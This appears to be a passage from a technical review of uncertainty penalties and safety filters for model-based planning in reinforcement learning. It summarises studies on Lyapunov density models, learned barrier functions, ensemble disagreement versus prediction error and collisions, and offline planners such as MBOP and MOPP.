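This approach also depends on a calibrated error estimate, because the margin is too small whenever the true error is larger than the bell curve implies. Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets, so Hewing and colleagues had to summarize 325 data points with 10 during each planning step. Research on robust MPC with these models continues, for example in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025).

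### Lyapunov density models

Terminal sets usually come from an engineer who already knows a safe controller. Kang and colleagues instead derive a set the agent can remain in from the training data. They start from the density P(s, a) of the data and the true dynamics s′ = f(s, a). A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G that satisfies two conditions:

- G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a) for every state and action.
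- For every state and action, some next action a′ gives G(s′, a′) ≤ G(s, a).

Suppose the agent takes an action with G(s, a) ≤ −log c. By the second condition, it then has a next action with G no higher than before, and the same holds at every later step if it keeps choosing such actions. By the first condition, the density at each of these steps is at least c, so the agent can stay at density c or above forever by only taking actions with G ≤ −log c. Because it always has a permitted next action, recursive feasibility follows without a separate terminal set.

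The least restrictive such function is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of maxₜ [−log P(sₜ, aₜ)].

It records the lowest density that the agent will have to pass through if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. To compute it, set G to −log P everywhere and then repeat the update

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}.

In the corridor, the updates carry the low density at position 3 back toward the start, one position at a time.

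| Position and move | Share of data | −log P | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, stay | 0.125% | 6.68 | 6.68 | 6.68 | 6.68 |
| 2, right | 12.5% | 2.08 | 6.68 | 6.68 | 6.68 |
| 1, right | 12.5% | 2.08 | 2.08 | 6.68 | 6.68 |
| 0, right | 12.5% | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 6.68 |
| 0, left | 12.5% | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The earlier limit of 80 examples in 800 corresponds to c = 0.1, or −log c = 2.30. Stepping right from 0 now exceeds the limit but stepping left doesn't, so even a planner that looks only one move ahead avoids the trap.

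An agent may be able to remain in only a small fraction of the states that the data cover. Kang and colleagues show this with a system that spirals outward unless a controller holds it back. When the data covered all states evenly but contained mostly weak actions, the agent could remain at high density only in a tiny region around the center. When the data came from a noisy stabilizing controller, the agent could do so in most of the high-density region. The data must include the actions that keep the system in place, which they may not do even if they cover the states evenly.

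In practice, a neural network has to learn G from recorded transitions, and Kang and colleagues bound the effect of its errors. Their general bound uses a discount factor γ below 1, which gives less weight to low densities further in the future. So even with no learning error, it guarantees only that the density after t steps is at least c raised to the power γ⁻ᵗ. For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this minimum falls to about 0.002 after 100 steps. With γ = 1 the guarantee doesn't decay, but the error analysis needs a further assumption about how the system settles down.

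Kang and colleagues tested the method with MPC on a simulated one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and a model of blood glucose control. At each method's best threshold, their constraint earned a higher average reward in all three tasks than limits on density or on ensemble variance. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, reached its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one.

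The theorem assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, with no outside disturbances. Of its assumptions, this one fails most easily. If a push moves the corridor agent from 0 to 1, or if the agent starts at 1, every path onward includes a move with at most one example.

### Barrier functions learned from safe demonstrations

A safety filter can apply the same reasoning to a controller that doesn't plan at all. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, build one from camera recordings of safe behavior. It relies on a control barrier function B, which is positive or zero inside a safe region and negative outside. The filter replaces a proposed action with the closest one that satisfies, in the simplest version,

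dB/dt ≥ −B.

When B is 0.5, it may fall at a rate of at most 0.5 per second, and when B is 0.01, at most 0.01 per second. An agent that starts inside the region can therefore approach the edge but never cross it.

The recordings contain no unsafe states, so Castañeda and colleagues generate substitutes. They train a network to estimate how likely the demonstrator was to take each action in a given state. They pick unlikely actions and use a learned latent model to predict one step ahead. Training pushes B below zero at the resulting states, above zero at the recorded ones, and toward satisfying the inequality for the recorded actions. Because the substitutes are only one step from the recorded states, they help place the boundary close to the data.

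In a simulated driving task, the controller's only command was for the car to drive straight ahead, although the corridor had four corners. Without a filter, the car spent 81% of the time in contact with a wall. The barrier filter reduced this to 1.6%, compared with 8.8% for the strictest filter based on action density and 79% for the best one based on ensemble variance. The density filter also changed the controller's commands far more than the barrier filter did. The two alternatives checked only the immediate action, and when none of 200 sampled actions met their limit, they applied the original command. This rule may partly explain their poor results, because it removes protection when the agent can't find a familiar action.

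Castañeda and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee that the agent stays in the training distribution, because training imposes the conditions only at individual points. The most fragile requirement is that the agent start in a familiar state. An exact barrier function that satisfied the inequality everywhere would also bring the agent back from unfamiliar states, because B is negative there and the inequality would force it to rise. This filter is trained to satisfy the inequality only at recorded states, so it may have no useful correction for a car that starts somewhere unfamiliar.

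### A certainty limit for neural ensembles

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, combine reachable sets with a hard limit on ensemble disagreement. Their filter, UPSi, takes an action proposed by a learning agent and searches for a valid plan whose first action is as close to it as possible. For each state variable, it computes

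certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance),

and it requires the average over all variables to be at least a threshold ξ. On the robot's familiar windy field, where the models predict noise but agree, certainty is 1. On the unfamiliar ground it is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. The designer has to tune ξ, although conformal prediction offers a way to set such thresholds from held-out data.

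UPSi requires the whole reachable set to meet the certainty limit, along with the usual constraints and a terminal set. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that under seven assumptions, an agent with a valid plan at the start has one at every later step. They construct each new plan by dropping the first action of the old one and adding an action from the terminal controller. Every action the agent executes then meets the certainty limit, so this result comes closest of these to proving that an ensemble-based agent stays in familiar states. However, the proof relies heavily on directly assuming that the newly computed regions fit inside the old ones.

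The calibrated error bound is again the easiest assumption to break, because the proof assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is unbiased wherever certainty is high. On the track with the patch of ice, the straight-line models have a noise variance of 0.01 and a disagreement variance of about 0.00005 in the middle of the gap, so certainty there is 0.995. That is higher than the 0.986 at 3 meters, where the data include pushes. UPSi would therefore let the cart onto the ice. UNISafe, the latent safety filter of Seo and colleagues, has the same weakness.

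Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the reachable sets on a simulated cart and pole, giving the method the true noise limit and smoothness constants. All 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the predicted sets. For their tests with learning agents, they replaced the guaranteed sets with bell-curve approximations, left out the feedback corrections and softened the constraints. They acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantees. On a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone, the simplified filter still led to fewer constraint violations than an earlier ensemble-based filter without a certainty limit, at similar returns. The two filters also compute their reachable sets differently, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the certainty limit.

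## Measurements of whether the uncertainty signal tracks error and danger

Most proofs about cautious planning assume some relation between uncertainty and the model's error, which experiments can test directly. For a penalty on disagreement to prevent harm, three conditions must hold. Disagreement must be high where the model's next prediction is wrong. Errors in single predictions must indicate when a whole rollout has gone wrong, because the planner scores whole rollouts. And the plans that the model mispredicts must be the dangerous ones. Evidence for one condition is easy to mistake for evidence for all three.

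An accident doesn't prove that any of these links failed, because even a perfect signal won't change the plan if the penalty weight λ is too small. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a wrong uncertainty estimate from an accurate warning that doesn't change the plan.

### From uncertainty to one-step error

Lu and colleagues compared six penalties with the model's true error in predicting the next state, using simulations of HalfCheetah and Hopper. In a transfer test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and tested it on data that other policies had collected in the same simulator. In a replay test, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They loaded each state and action from these policies' imagined rollouts into the simulator and compared the simulator's next state with the model's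 prediction. The replay test is closer to planning because its actions came from policies optimized for predicted reward.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a penalty ranks predictions in exactly the order of their errors and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
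| Ensemble standard deviation, including noise | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance, including noise | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest pairwise disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

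The first four penalties give similar results despite their different formulas. The last two are fragile because they rely heavily on the exact shape of each network's predicted bell curve. For example, moving an outcome 0.3 away from the center of a bell curve lowers its log-likelihood by 4.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and by 450 if it is 0.01.

For HalfCheetah, even the best correlation fell from 0.82 in the transfer test to 0.61 in the replay test. If disagreement and error followed a joint normal distribution, the penalty would be larger for the less accurate of two predictions about 81% of the time at a correlation of 0.82 and 72% at 0.61. Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties need to better detect the errors that optimization produces. Their replay test may still be too easy, because its policies didn't also search for low disagreement, as a planner with a penalty does.

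Large errors are easier to detect than small differences in error. When one prediction was drawn at random from the worst 1% and another from the rest, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for the worse prediction 93% of the time. But such errors are rare, so most flagged predictions would still be false alarms. Average precision, roughly the share of flagged predictions that are correctly flagged, averaged over possible thresholds, was only 0.25. A cut-off strict enough to catch most of the worst errors would also reject many accurate predictions.

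The same penalties were worse at detecting distance from the training data than at detecting model errors. The ensemble standard deviation ranked a state-action pair from the farthest 10% above a closer one 79% of the time, and ranked a prediction from the worst 10% above a more accurate one 90% of the time. One Hopper rollout contained a bad prediction close to the data and accurate predictions far from it. Lu and colleagues suspect that policies benefit from learning from such distant but accurate predictions. For an agent that has to stay in familiar states, however, low disagreement is a weaker guarantee of familiarity than of accuracy.

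A penalty can also rank errors well but be far too small. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published world model of a four-legged robot. The model's designers train a policy with a reward penalty based on disagreement among five ensemble members. On 20 stretches of recorded walking, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error over 100 predicted steps. It also ranked errors better than a count of the steps predicted so far, so the correlation isn't only due to errors growing over time.

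If the disagreement were correctly scaled, about 68% of errors would be smaller than one standard deviation. Only 16% were that small at the first step, and 4.6% over 100 steps. Multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 would have brought the first-step figure to 68%, which a designer could do by raising λ. The factor needed over 100 steps was 31, so no single λ would match the error at both horizons.

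Singh traces part of the shortfall to the way the ensemble is built. The members share 89% of their parameters, so they can't disagree about anything the shared part misses. The software also feeds the average prediction back to all the members at every step, so disagreement doesn't accumulate, and at step 100 it reflects only that one step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. Park and Levine's planner also follows the average prediction, so its penalty should have the same limitation. A lower confidence bound computed from separate rollouts avoids that limitation.

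Singh found a further fault that would disable MOPO's penalty, which relies on the spread that each network predicts. This software draws a random sample from the predicted bell curve and trains on the squared error of that sample. For a true outcome y, the average loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is lowest when σ is zero, however noisy the world is. The predicted spread had shrunk to about 1/1,800 of the error. The designers compute their penalty from disagreement instead, so the fault doesn't affect it, but anyone who swapped in MOPO's formula would get a penalty close to zero everywhere.

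These measurements come from one robot with one gait, and the model may have been trained on the same recordings. Singh did not train a policy or run a planner, so it is unknown how much harm the undersized penalty would do.

### From one-step error to a whole rollout

Lu and colleagues found that errors in individual rollouts tend to come in spikes, after which the predictions can become accurate again. Across 30,000 imagined trajectories, the typical error still rose with time in nearly all datasets. But they restarted the simulator from every imagined state, so they measured only the error in each next-step prediction. If a model wrongly moves a car two lanes to the left at step 3 and makes no further mistakes, the measured error is zero from step 4 onward, although the imagined car stays two lanes away from the real one. Disagreement would correctly be low at those later steps, but the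 plan would still be wrong.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in recurrent state-space models, the latent world models used by the Dreamer family of agents. These models correct their latent state whenever a new camera image arrives, but an imagined rollout has no new images, so nothing corrects the prediction.

Berger and colleagues used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a cheetah, hopping on one leg, and running on two legs. They trained five world models per task from different random seeds, each with an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. For each model, they chose the ten recorded or imagined states with the lowest ensemble disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts. They ran ten rollouts of 50 steps from each start and decoded the predicted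 body positions. They then executed the same actions in the simulator and measured the distance between the predicted and actual positions.

From unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level of the familiar starts, while the predicted body drifted further from the real one. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low throughout, although the physical error also grew. When the model received images along the way, its errors from unfamiliar starts were large at first but then shrank.

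In rollouts from 1,000 random starts for each trained model, Berger and colleagues found that the model also consistently predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator when it received no new images. Its predictions were accurate when it did receive images.

They propose that the latent dynamics pull rollouts toward regions with plenty of training data, whether or not the real body would go there. If a running cheetah stumbles, for example, the model might predict that it resumes its usual stride. All five networks were trained on many examples of that stride, so their predictions agree. The stride also has a high predicted reward, because a good runner produced much of the data. Seo and colleagues' jumping car is a more abrupt example of this.

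The evidence for this pull is qualitative. Berger and colleagues compressed the latent states of the best-trained model for each task into two dimensions and drew arrows for the average direction of movement. The most uncertain rollout moved into the main streams of arrows. In contrast, when an ensemble directly predicted body positions and speeds, its rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable. Two-dimensional pictures of large latent spaces can be misleading, and Berger and colleagues present the patterns as observations rather than definitive findings.

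Their way of choosing starts may also exaggerate the fall in disagreement, because states picked for extremely high disagreement will usually be followed by states with less, even without any pull toward the data. But this can't explain why the physical error kept growing, or why disagreement didn't signal the error from the familiar starts.

A trained policy chose the actions in these rollouts, so they are indirect evidence about planning. A planner that treats low disagreement as a sign of accuracy could do worse, because it searches for plans that combine high predicted reward with low uncertainty. Suppose two 50-step plans would earn the same reward. The first has a disagreement of 0.1 at every step, for a total of 5. The second has a disagreement of 1 for five steps, then its rollout enters a familiar region and disagreement drops to 0.1, for a total of 9.5. If the model overestimates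 the second plan's reward by 0.2 at each of the last 45 steps, its predicted total is 9 points too high, and the planner rejects it only if λ is above 2. If disagreement had stayed at 1 to the end, any λ above 0.2 would have been enough to reject it.

Penalizing the largest disagreement along the plan, instead of the sum, would preserve the warning from those five steps. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, preserve it by multiplication. They cite Berger and colleagues for the point that a score for each step misses what happened earlier in the rollout. Their model interprets its own outputs as an amount of evidence S for each prediction and computes

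doubt = W/(W + S),

where W is a constant. With W = 2, the doubt is 1% for S = 198 and 50% for S = 2. Trust in a step is roughly one minus its doubt, and every predicted reward counts in proportion to the product of the trust in all the steps before it. After one step with a doubt of 50%, all later rewards count about half. In a navigation test, an agent that acted on this score reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 for the original model.

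In tasks where each step gives a reward of −1, multiplying rewards by trust would favor uncertain plans, as ending a rollout with zero reward does. Neither remedy would help with the rollouts from familiar starts if doubt in those rollouts stayed as low as disagreement did.

Running a separate rollout for each ensemble member might help, as it did for Singh's robot. Berger and colleagues measured one-step disagreement along a single rollout, so their results don't cover a planner that compares five complete rollouts. But if every member's predictions drift toward the same familiar region, the separate rollouts would also converge.

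The closest thing to a follow-up is *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026), which uses different architectures. It studied five independently trained versions of PreJEPA, a visual world model, on a simulated cheetah, predicting five steps ahead. When the states and actions resembled those of a trained policy, the models' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their prediction error. With random behavior, the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation weakened when either the starting situation or the actions became less familiar. This is a problem for planners that begin by sampling random actions, because they rely on the penalty to rank those candidates.

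The predicted states also moved toward the training data and away from the states the simulator reached, which fits the explanation in *Biased Dreams*. But the combined test for attraction that Vakalis specified in advance did not establish that attraction occurred, and Vakalis doesn't offer it as the cause.

The correlation was higher in two other models. Across a mix of familiar and unfamiliar situations, it was 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel. Vakalis also tested a score that gave equal weight to disagreement and distance from the training data. This score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone in PreJEPA, but slightly worse in the other two models. Adding a distance penalty therefore doesn't always improve error detection, although it may still help keep an agent near its training data.

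### From model error to harm

The size of a prediction error doesn't determine how much it affects the choice of plan. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) split each model's error into a part shared by all candidate plans and a part that differs between them. If a model predicts that every plan ends 10 centimeters too far to the left, the shared error may be large, but the best plan can still rank first. They tested four types of latent model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 candidate plans per start. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between plans improved their ranking more than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. With another model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks.

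A world model can have a small average error and still miss a dangerous outcome. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that the futures that matter most for safety aren't necessarily the most frequent, and that if a model leaves one out, scoring its predictions for risk afterward can't reliably recover it. For example, if no member of an ensemble represents a child behind a parked van, every member will predict a clear road.

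Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, measured harm itself. In this simulation, a robot has to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-meter arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It senses its surroundings through 32 laser beams, known as lidar, that reach 5 meters, so it never observes the full state of the arena. At each step the planner compares 50 plans of 10 steps. Each plan's cost is mainly its predicted final distance from the goal plus λ times a risk signal. Wang kept the model and planner fixed and compared four signals:

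- **Disagreement** is the spread of the predictions of an ensemble of three models.
- **Lidar margin** is the shortest distance to an obstacle from any predicted position, with the obstacles held where the robot currently observes them.
- **Time to collision** is the number of steps until a predicted position comes within 0.4 meters of an obstacle.
- **Collision predictor** is a small network trained on about 50,000 states and actions, labeled by whether a collision followed.

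The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision, out of 200 for each setting.

| λ | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Lidar margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Penalizing disagreement was the only change that made collisions more frequent. Wang attributes this to the models disagreeing most in open areas with little data, whereas collisions happen at the edges of obstacles. A moving obstacle's path is easy to predict once the robot has seen it, so the models agree about the obstacle even when it is about to hit the robot. A planner that avoids disagreement can therefore steer the robot out of an open area and into a narrow passage between obstacles.

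Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.108, so one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang calls disagreement anti-correlated with safety in this setting, but states with more disagreement were on average slightly closer to obstacles. The calculation also averages disagreement over 20 possible actions in each state. This removes the differences between actions, even though a planner can choose only its actions at a given moment.

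The rise from 26% to 34%, or from 52 collisions to 68, is less certain than the advantage of the other signals. Treating the two sets of episodes as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08. Wang ran the same 200 arenas under every setting, which allows a more sensitive test, but reports such a test only for disagreement against the collision predictor, where the difference is clear (p < 0.0001). The starting rate of 26% is also puzzling, because it matches none of the rates in Wang's main comparison of four world models without a risk signal, which were 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%. The choice of model therefore affected the collision rate more than raising λ on disagreement.

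The setup limits how far the result generalizes. Three models give only a rough estimate of disagreement. With only 50 candidates, far fewer than the 9,000 in a typical CEM search, a planner may miss a route that is both predictable and clear of obstacles. But a larger search could also exploit more model errors, so it isn't clear which way it would change the result.

The rival signals also had information that disagreement lacks, so it isn't surprising that they did better. A collision in this simulator means coming too close to an obstacle, so the lidar margin measures harm almost directly. The collision predictor learned from labeled collisions. A designer who knows the hazard and can measure it is better off using that measurement. Disagreement is more useful for hazards that nobody has listed or recorded, and this simulator contained none. Wang tested the signals one at a time, so the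 study doesn't show whether adding a disagreement penalty would improve a planner that already uses a lidar margin.

Wang also doesn't report how often the robot reached its goal under each penalty. Episodes end after at most 200 steps, so a robot could avoid most collisions by making little progress, and Wang warns that too large a λ suppresses goal-reaching. The study also doesn't measure whether penalizing disagreement kept the robot in more familiar states. The penalty may have done that and still led to more collisions.

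Wang limits the claim to partly observed settings with sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe outcomes, and accepts that uncertainty penalties work better in smooth, fully observed tasks. Lu and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah and Hopper are closer to the latter, but they measured error rather than harm. No independent group appears to have repeated Wang's collision test, but CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar road scenes, could be used to compare uncertainty with crashes in a similar way.

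Wang's result also depends on the training data. A penalty on disagreement favors situations that the models predict well, and if the data contain many crashes, the models may predict crashes well too. Familiar states would be mostly safe if the recordings came from careful drivers, but if they came from a robot that often hits things, a planner could stay close to its data and keep having accidents.

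## Simulator tests of planners that learn from a fixed dataset

A penalty that tracks the model's errors is useful only if it leads the planner to better actions. Researchers usually test this in a simulator. They train a world model on recorded data, give the agent no further practice, and record its score when it plans in the simulator.

### What these tests isolate

PETS retrains its model after every trial, but in an offline test the model stays fixed, so its errors are the same in every episode. If researchers run the same planner on the same model with and without a penalty, any difference in score beyond chance comes from the penalty.

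Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (*stable-worldmodel*, 2026) note that at least five recent papers each reimplemented CEM, with varying fidelity. They also note that standard benchmarks often test a model under conditions close to its training data. An uncertainty penalty has little effect in such a test, because the agent has few reasons to enter unfamiliar states.

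Researchers usually report an average return or a success rate, but not the share of time the agent spent in unfamiliar states. They could easily measure how far each state is from the dataset, because a simulator provides the exact state at every step. Without that measurement, a higher score could mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes in unfamiliar states, not that it spends less time in them.

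The ban on practice is also less strict than it sounds. In *Model-Based Offline Planning*, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020) searched a grid of settings for each dataset and left methods for choosing a model offline to future work. Scores obtained this way show what a planner can do after careful tuning, which may not be possible on a real robot.

### Sampling plans near recorded behavior

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold's planner, MBOP, has no uncertainty penalty. It stays near the data by sampling actions similar to the recorded ones. It uses three ensembles, usually of three networks each: a world model, an imitation policy that predicts the action the recorded controller would take, and a value function that estimates the return after the plan ends. At each time step, MBOP does the following:

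1. Start a rollout from the current state, with one member of the world model and one of the imitation policy.
2. At each predicted state, take the imitation policy's action, add random noise, and blend the result with the previous plan.
3. Add up the rewards, averaged over all the world models, and then add the value function's estimate for the final state.
4. Repeat for N rollouts, and average their actions with weights exp(κR), where R is a rollout's predicted return and κ sets how strongly the best rollouts dominate.
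5. Execute the first action.

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tested the effect of imitation by replacing the policy's suggestions with draws from a bell curve. The table shows average returns on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, where a return of about 900 is near optimal.

| Recorded steps | With imitation policy | Without imitation policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 775 | 87 |
| 250,000 | 845 | 269 |
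| 1,000,000 | 797 | 411 |
| 2,000,000 | 872 | 824 |
| 5,000,000 | 909 | 784 |

Staying near recorded actions raised returns by hundreds of points when data were scarce and by much less when they were plentiful. A four-legged robot showed the same pattern. With 5,000 recorded steps, the return was 974 when the planner stayed near recorded actions and 562 when it did not. With 500,000 steps, the returns were 995 and 994. A model trained on more data is accurate for more actions, so the planner has less need to stay near the recorded ones.

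On the D4RL datasets, the gap looks even larger, but part of it may come from how the test was set up. For a Hopper dataset that included expert runs, the average return was 1,782 with the imitation policy and 152 without it. Both versions drew their random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the bell curve that replaced the policy was centered on zero, the planner without the policy could consider only tiny movements. The Walker tests above are a fairer comparison because the noise level was chosen separately for each version.

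Imitation can also lower the return when the recorded behavior is poor. On a D4RL dataset of random behavior for another two-legged robot, Walker2d, MBOP scored 371 with the imitation policy and 485 without it. Training on only the best episodes can help. With 25,000 recorded steps on the four-legged robot, MBOP scored 973 when its imitation policy and value function learned from the best tenth of the episodes, and 115 when they learned from all of them.

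### Discarding uncertain rollouts

Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, argue that MBOP stays too close to recorded behavior. A world model may generalize well to some actions that are rare in the data, but a planner that never considers those actions can't benefit. Their planner, MOPP, samples more widely and then removes rollouts on which the models disagree.

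MOPP's imitation policy predicts an average and a spread for each action, and MOPP widens the spread. At every predicted state, it draws several actions and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. It then computes the square of MOReL's largest pairwise disagreement at every step of every rollout. MOPP keeps the rollouts whose steps are all below a threshold L and averages their actions with the same exponential weights as MBOP.

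MOPP always keeps at least a fifth of the rollouts, so the cut-off is not a hard one. If only 5 out of 100 pass, it restores the 15 others with the lowest total disagreement, however high that is. It then weights the rollouts by predicted return alone. With κ = 3, a restored rollout gets about 400 times the weight of a familiar one whose predicted return is 2 points lower. The planner can therefore still follow an uncertain plan when few familiar ones are available, which is when a cut-off would matter most.

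The threshold is fairly strict for long plans. Zhan and colleagues set it near the 85th percentile of disagreement on the recorded data, so about 15% of the recorded steps would fail the check. If failures were independent, about 72% of recorded two-step sequences would pass, but only about 20% of ten-step sequences. MOPP planned two to ten steps ahead for the three D4RL robots and relied on a value function beyond that. With a two-step plan, the check can't detect a fall that begins at the third step.

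The following table averages the scores that Zhan and colleagues report for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. MOPO trains a policy in advance, so its scores are only indirect evidence about planning.

| Recorded data | MBOP | MOPP | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 8.4 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| Partly trained policy | 44.8 | 52.4 | 29.4 |
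| Mixed data from a policy's training | 21.5 | 31.3 | 53.2 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 77.1 | 98.2 | 43.9 |

MOPP scored higher than MBOP on 10 of the 12 datasets behind these averages, and on 10 of 12 datasets for a simulated hand that twirls a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. Both planners did poorly with random data, which contains little behavior worth imitating. MOPO benefits more from varied data because its models learn about more situations and its policy isn't tied to the recorded actions.

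These scores don't show how much pruning contributed, because MOPP also differs from MBOP in its networks, sampling and choice of actions. Zhan and colleagues tested pruning alone on one dataset, Walker2d with expert data. With moderately wide sampling, pruning made the return higher and more consistent. With very wide sampling, pruning no longer worked, because most rollouts were unreliable and MOPP had to restore some of them.

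The return was highest at a threshold of L = 2 and lower at both a strict threshold of 0.1 and a loose one of 10. A planner that tolerates almost no disagreement therefore rejects useful plans. The threshold listed for the same dataset in the main experiments is 7, so the main score may understate what pruning can achieve there.

In another test, Zhan and colleagues gave the running robot a speed limit of 10. They found that adding a penalty to either the reward or the disagreement measure greatly reduced violations, with little loss of return. Counting steps outside the data in the same way would have shown whether pruning kept the robot in familiar states.

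### A penalty on a restricted set of actions

Park and Levine add their disagreement penalty to MPPI, but first change the actions available to the planner. Their method, Predictable MDP Abstraction, learns a decoder that turns an abstract action into a motor command. Training rewards the decoder for abstract actions whose results are easy to predict and different from one another. It also rewards disagreement while the agent gathers data, to encourage exploration, although the planner later penalizes disagreement.

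Unlike in a strict offline test, the agent in this experiment collects its own data. But it does so without knowing the later tasks, and the model gets no task-specific training. Park and Levine tested the approach on 13 tasks with seven simulated bodies, running each experiment eight times.

In the main comparison, every method used a disagreement penalty with its own tuned weight, so the results compare ways of collecting data and defining actions, not the effect of the penalty. Only Predictable MDP Abstraction succeeded with Ant, a four-legged robot. Planning with ordinary models often made the robot flip over, even with the penalty.

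In a separate test, removing the penalty had little effect on HalfCheetah scores but generally made performance less steady for more complex robots. Removing the exploration bonus also lowered performance on the harder tasks. The published comparison consists of learning curves, so the benefit is hard to state as a single number.

Park and Levine also trained an ordinary model on the data their method had collected. Planning with that model and the penalty was enough for HalfCheetah, but not for robots that could fall or flip over. Restricting the actions in advance helped those robots because the decoder had learned to avoid movements whose effects appear only after the planning horizon, and the penalty can't account for those effects.

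Indirect evidence suggests that a penalty doesn't eliminate model exploitation. When Park and Levine trained policies inside ordinary models on rollouts of up to 200 steps, again with the penalty, the predicted return was still well above the return in the simulator. The underlying prediction errors remained substantial even in networks with layers of 2,048 units instead of 256, although the simulator has no randomness.

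### Three uncertainty signals in a small video game

*Acting in the Face of Uncertainty* (van Wolfswinkel, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, offers a more direct comparison. It used MinAtar Breakout, a small version of the game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. The world model learned from 5 million recorded frames, mostly from a nearly optimal player that made some random moves. The planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and concentrates on promising branches. It ran 128 simulations per move, looked up to 32 moves ahead, and subtracted a penalty from each predicted reward.

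The study compared three signals of uncertainty:

- **Counts.** The penalty was β/√n for a state and action recorded n times, with n set to at least 1. The thesis calls this a lower confidence bound, although it uses counts rather than the spread of several models' predictions.
- **Ensemble.** Five networks learned from the same data, and the penalty was β times the standard deviation of their predicted rewards.
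- **Dropout.** One network made ten predictions with a random selection of its units switched off each time. Their standard deviation, times β, was the penalty.

The table gives the average score and its standard error over three trained models, each tested in 100 games.

| Planner | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.28 | 0.44 |
| Ensemble penalty | 10.59 | 1.58 |
| Count limit | 9.89 | 0.57 |
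| Dropout penalty | 5.61 | 0.34 |

The ensemble did best with β = 0.5. Larger penalties lowered its score, eventually to zero. Van Wolfswinkel reports that the ensemble improved on the single model only with the penalty on, so the gain didn't come just from having five networks. But the evidence is limited because it comes from only three trained ensembles. Treating them as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the gain over the single model. The reported β was also the best of those tried, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. And this penalty measures disagreement about rewards, which can be low even in unfamiliar states.

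The dropout penalty didn't help in the main test. Dropout weakens a network by switching off units, and the spread of the network's predictions may be a poor measure of what it hasn't learned.

The count penalty didn't help either, even though it measured familiarity directly. The "Count limit" row shows a different rule, which barred the search from any state and action recorded together too rarely. Its gain over the planner without a penalty is clearer than the ensemble's (p of about 0.01 by the same calculation). But to look up counts, the search ran its candidate actions in the real game and checked where they led, which gave it information a deployed agent wouldn't have. Van Wolfswinkel therefore treats the result as an upper limit on what counts could achieve.

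Surprisingly, the limit worked when a fixed penalty on the same rare actions did not. Tree search may partly explain this. A standard tree search scores an action by averaging the simulations that pass through it. Suppose an action has one familiar continuation worth 1 point and three unfamiliar ones that each score −5 after the penalty. If the search tries each once, the action's average is −3.5, even though the agent could choose the familiar continuation. Barring the unfamiliar ones raises the average to 1. A planner that scores each complete plan separately doesn't have this problem.

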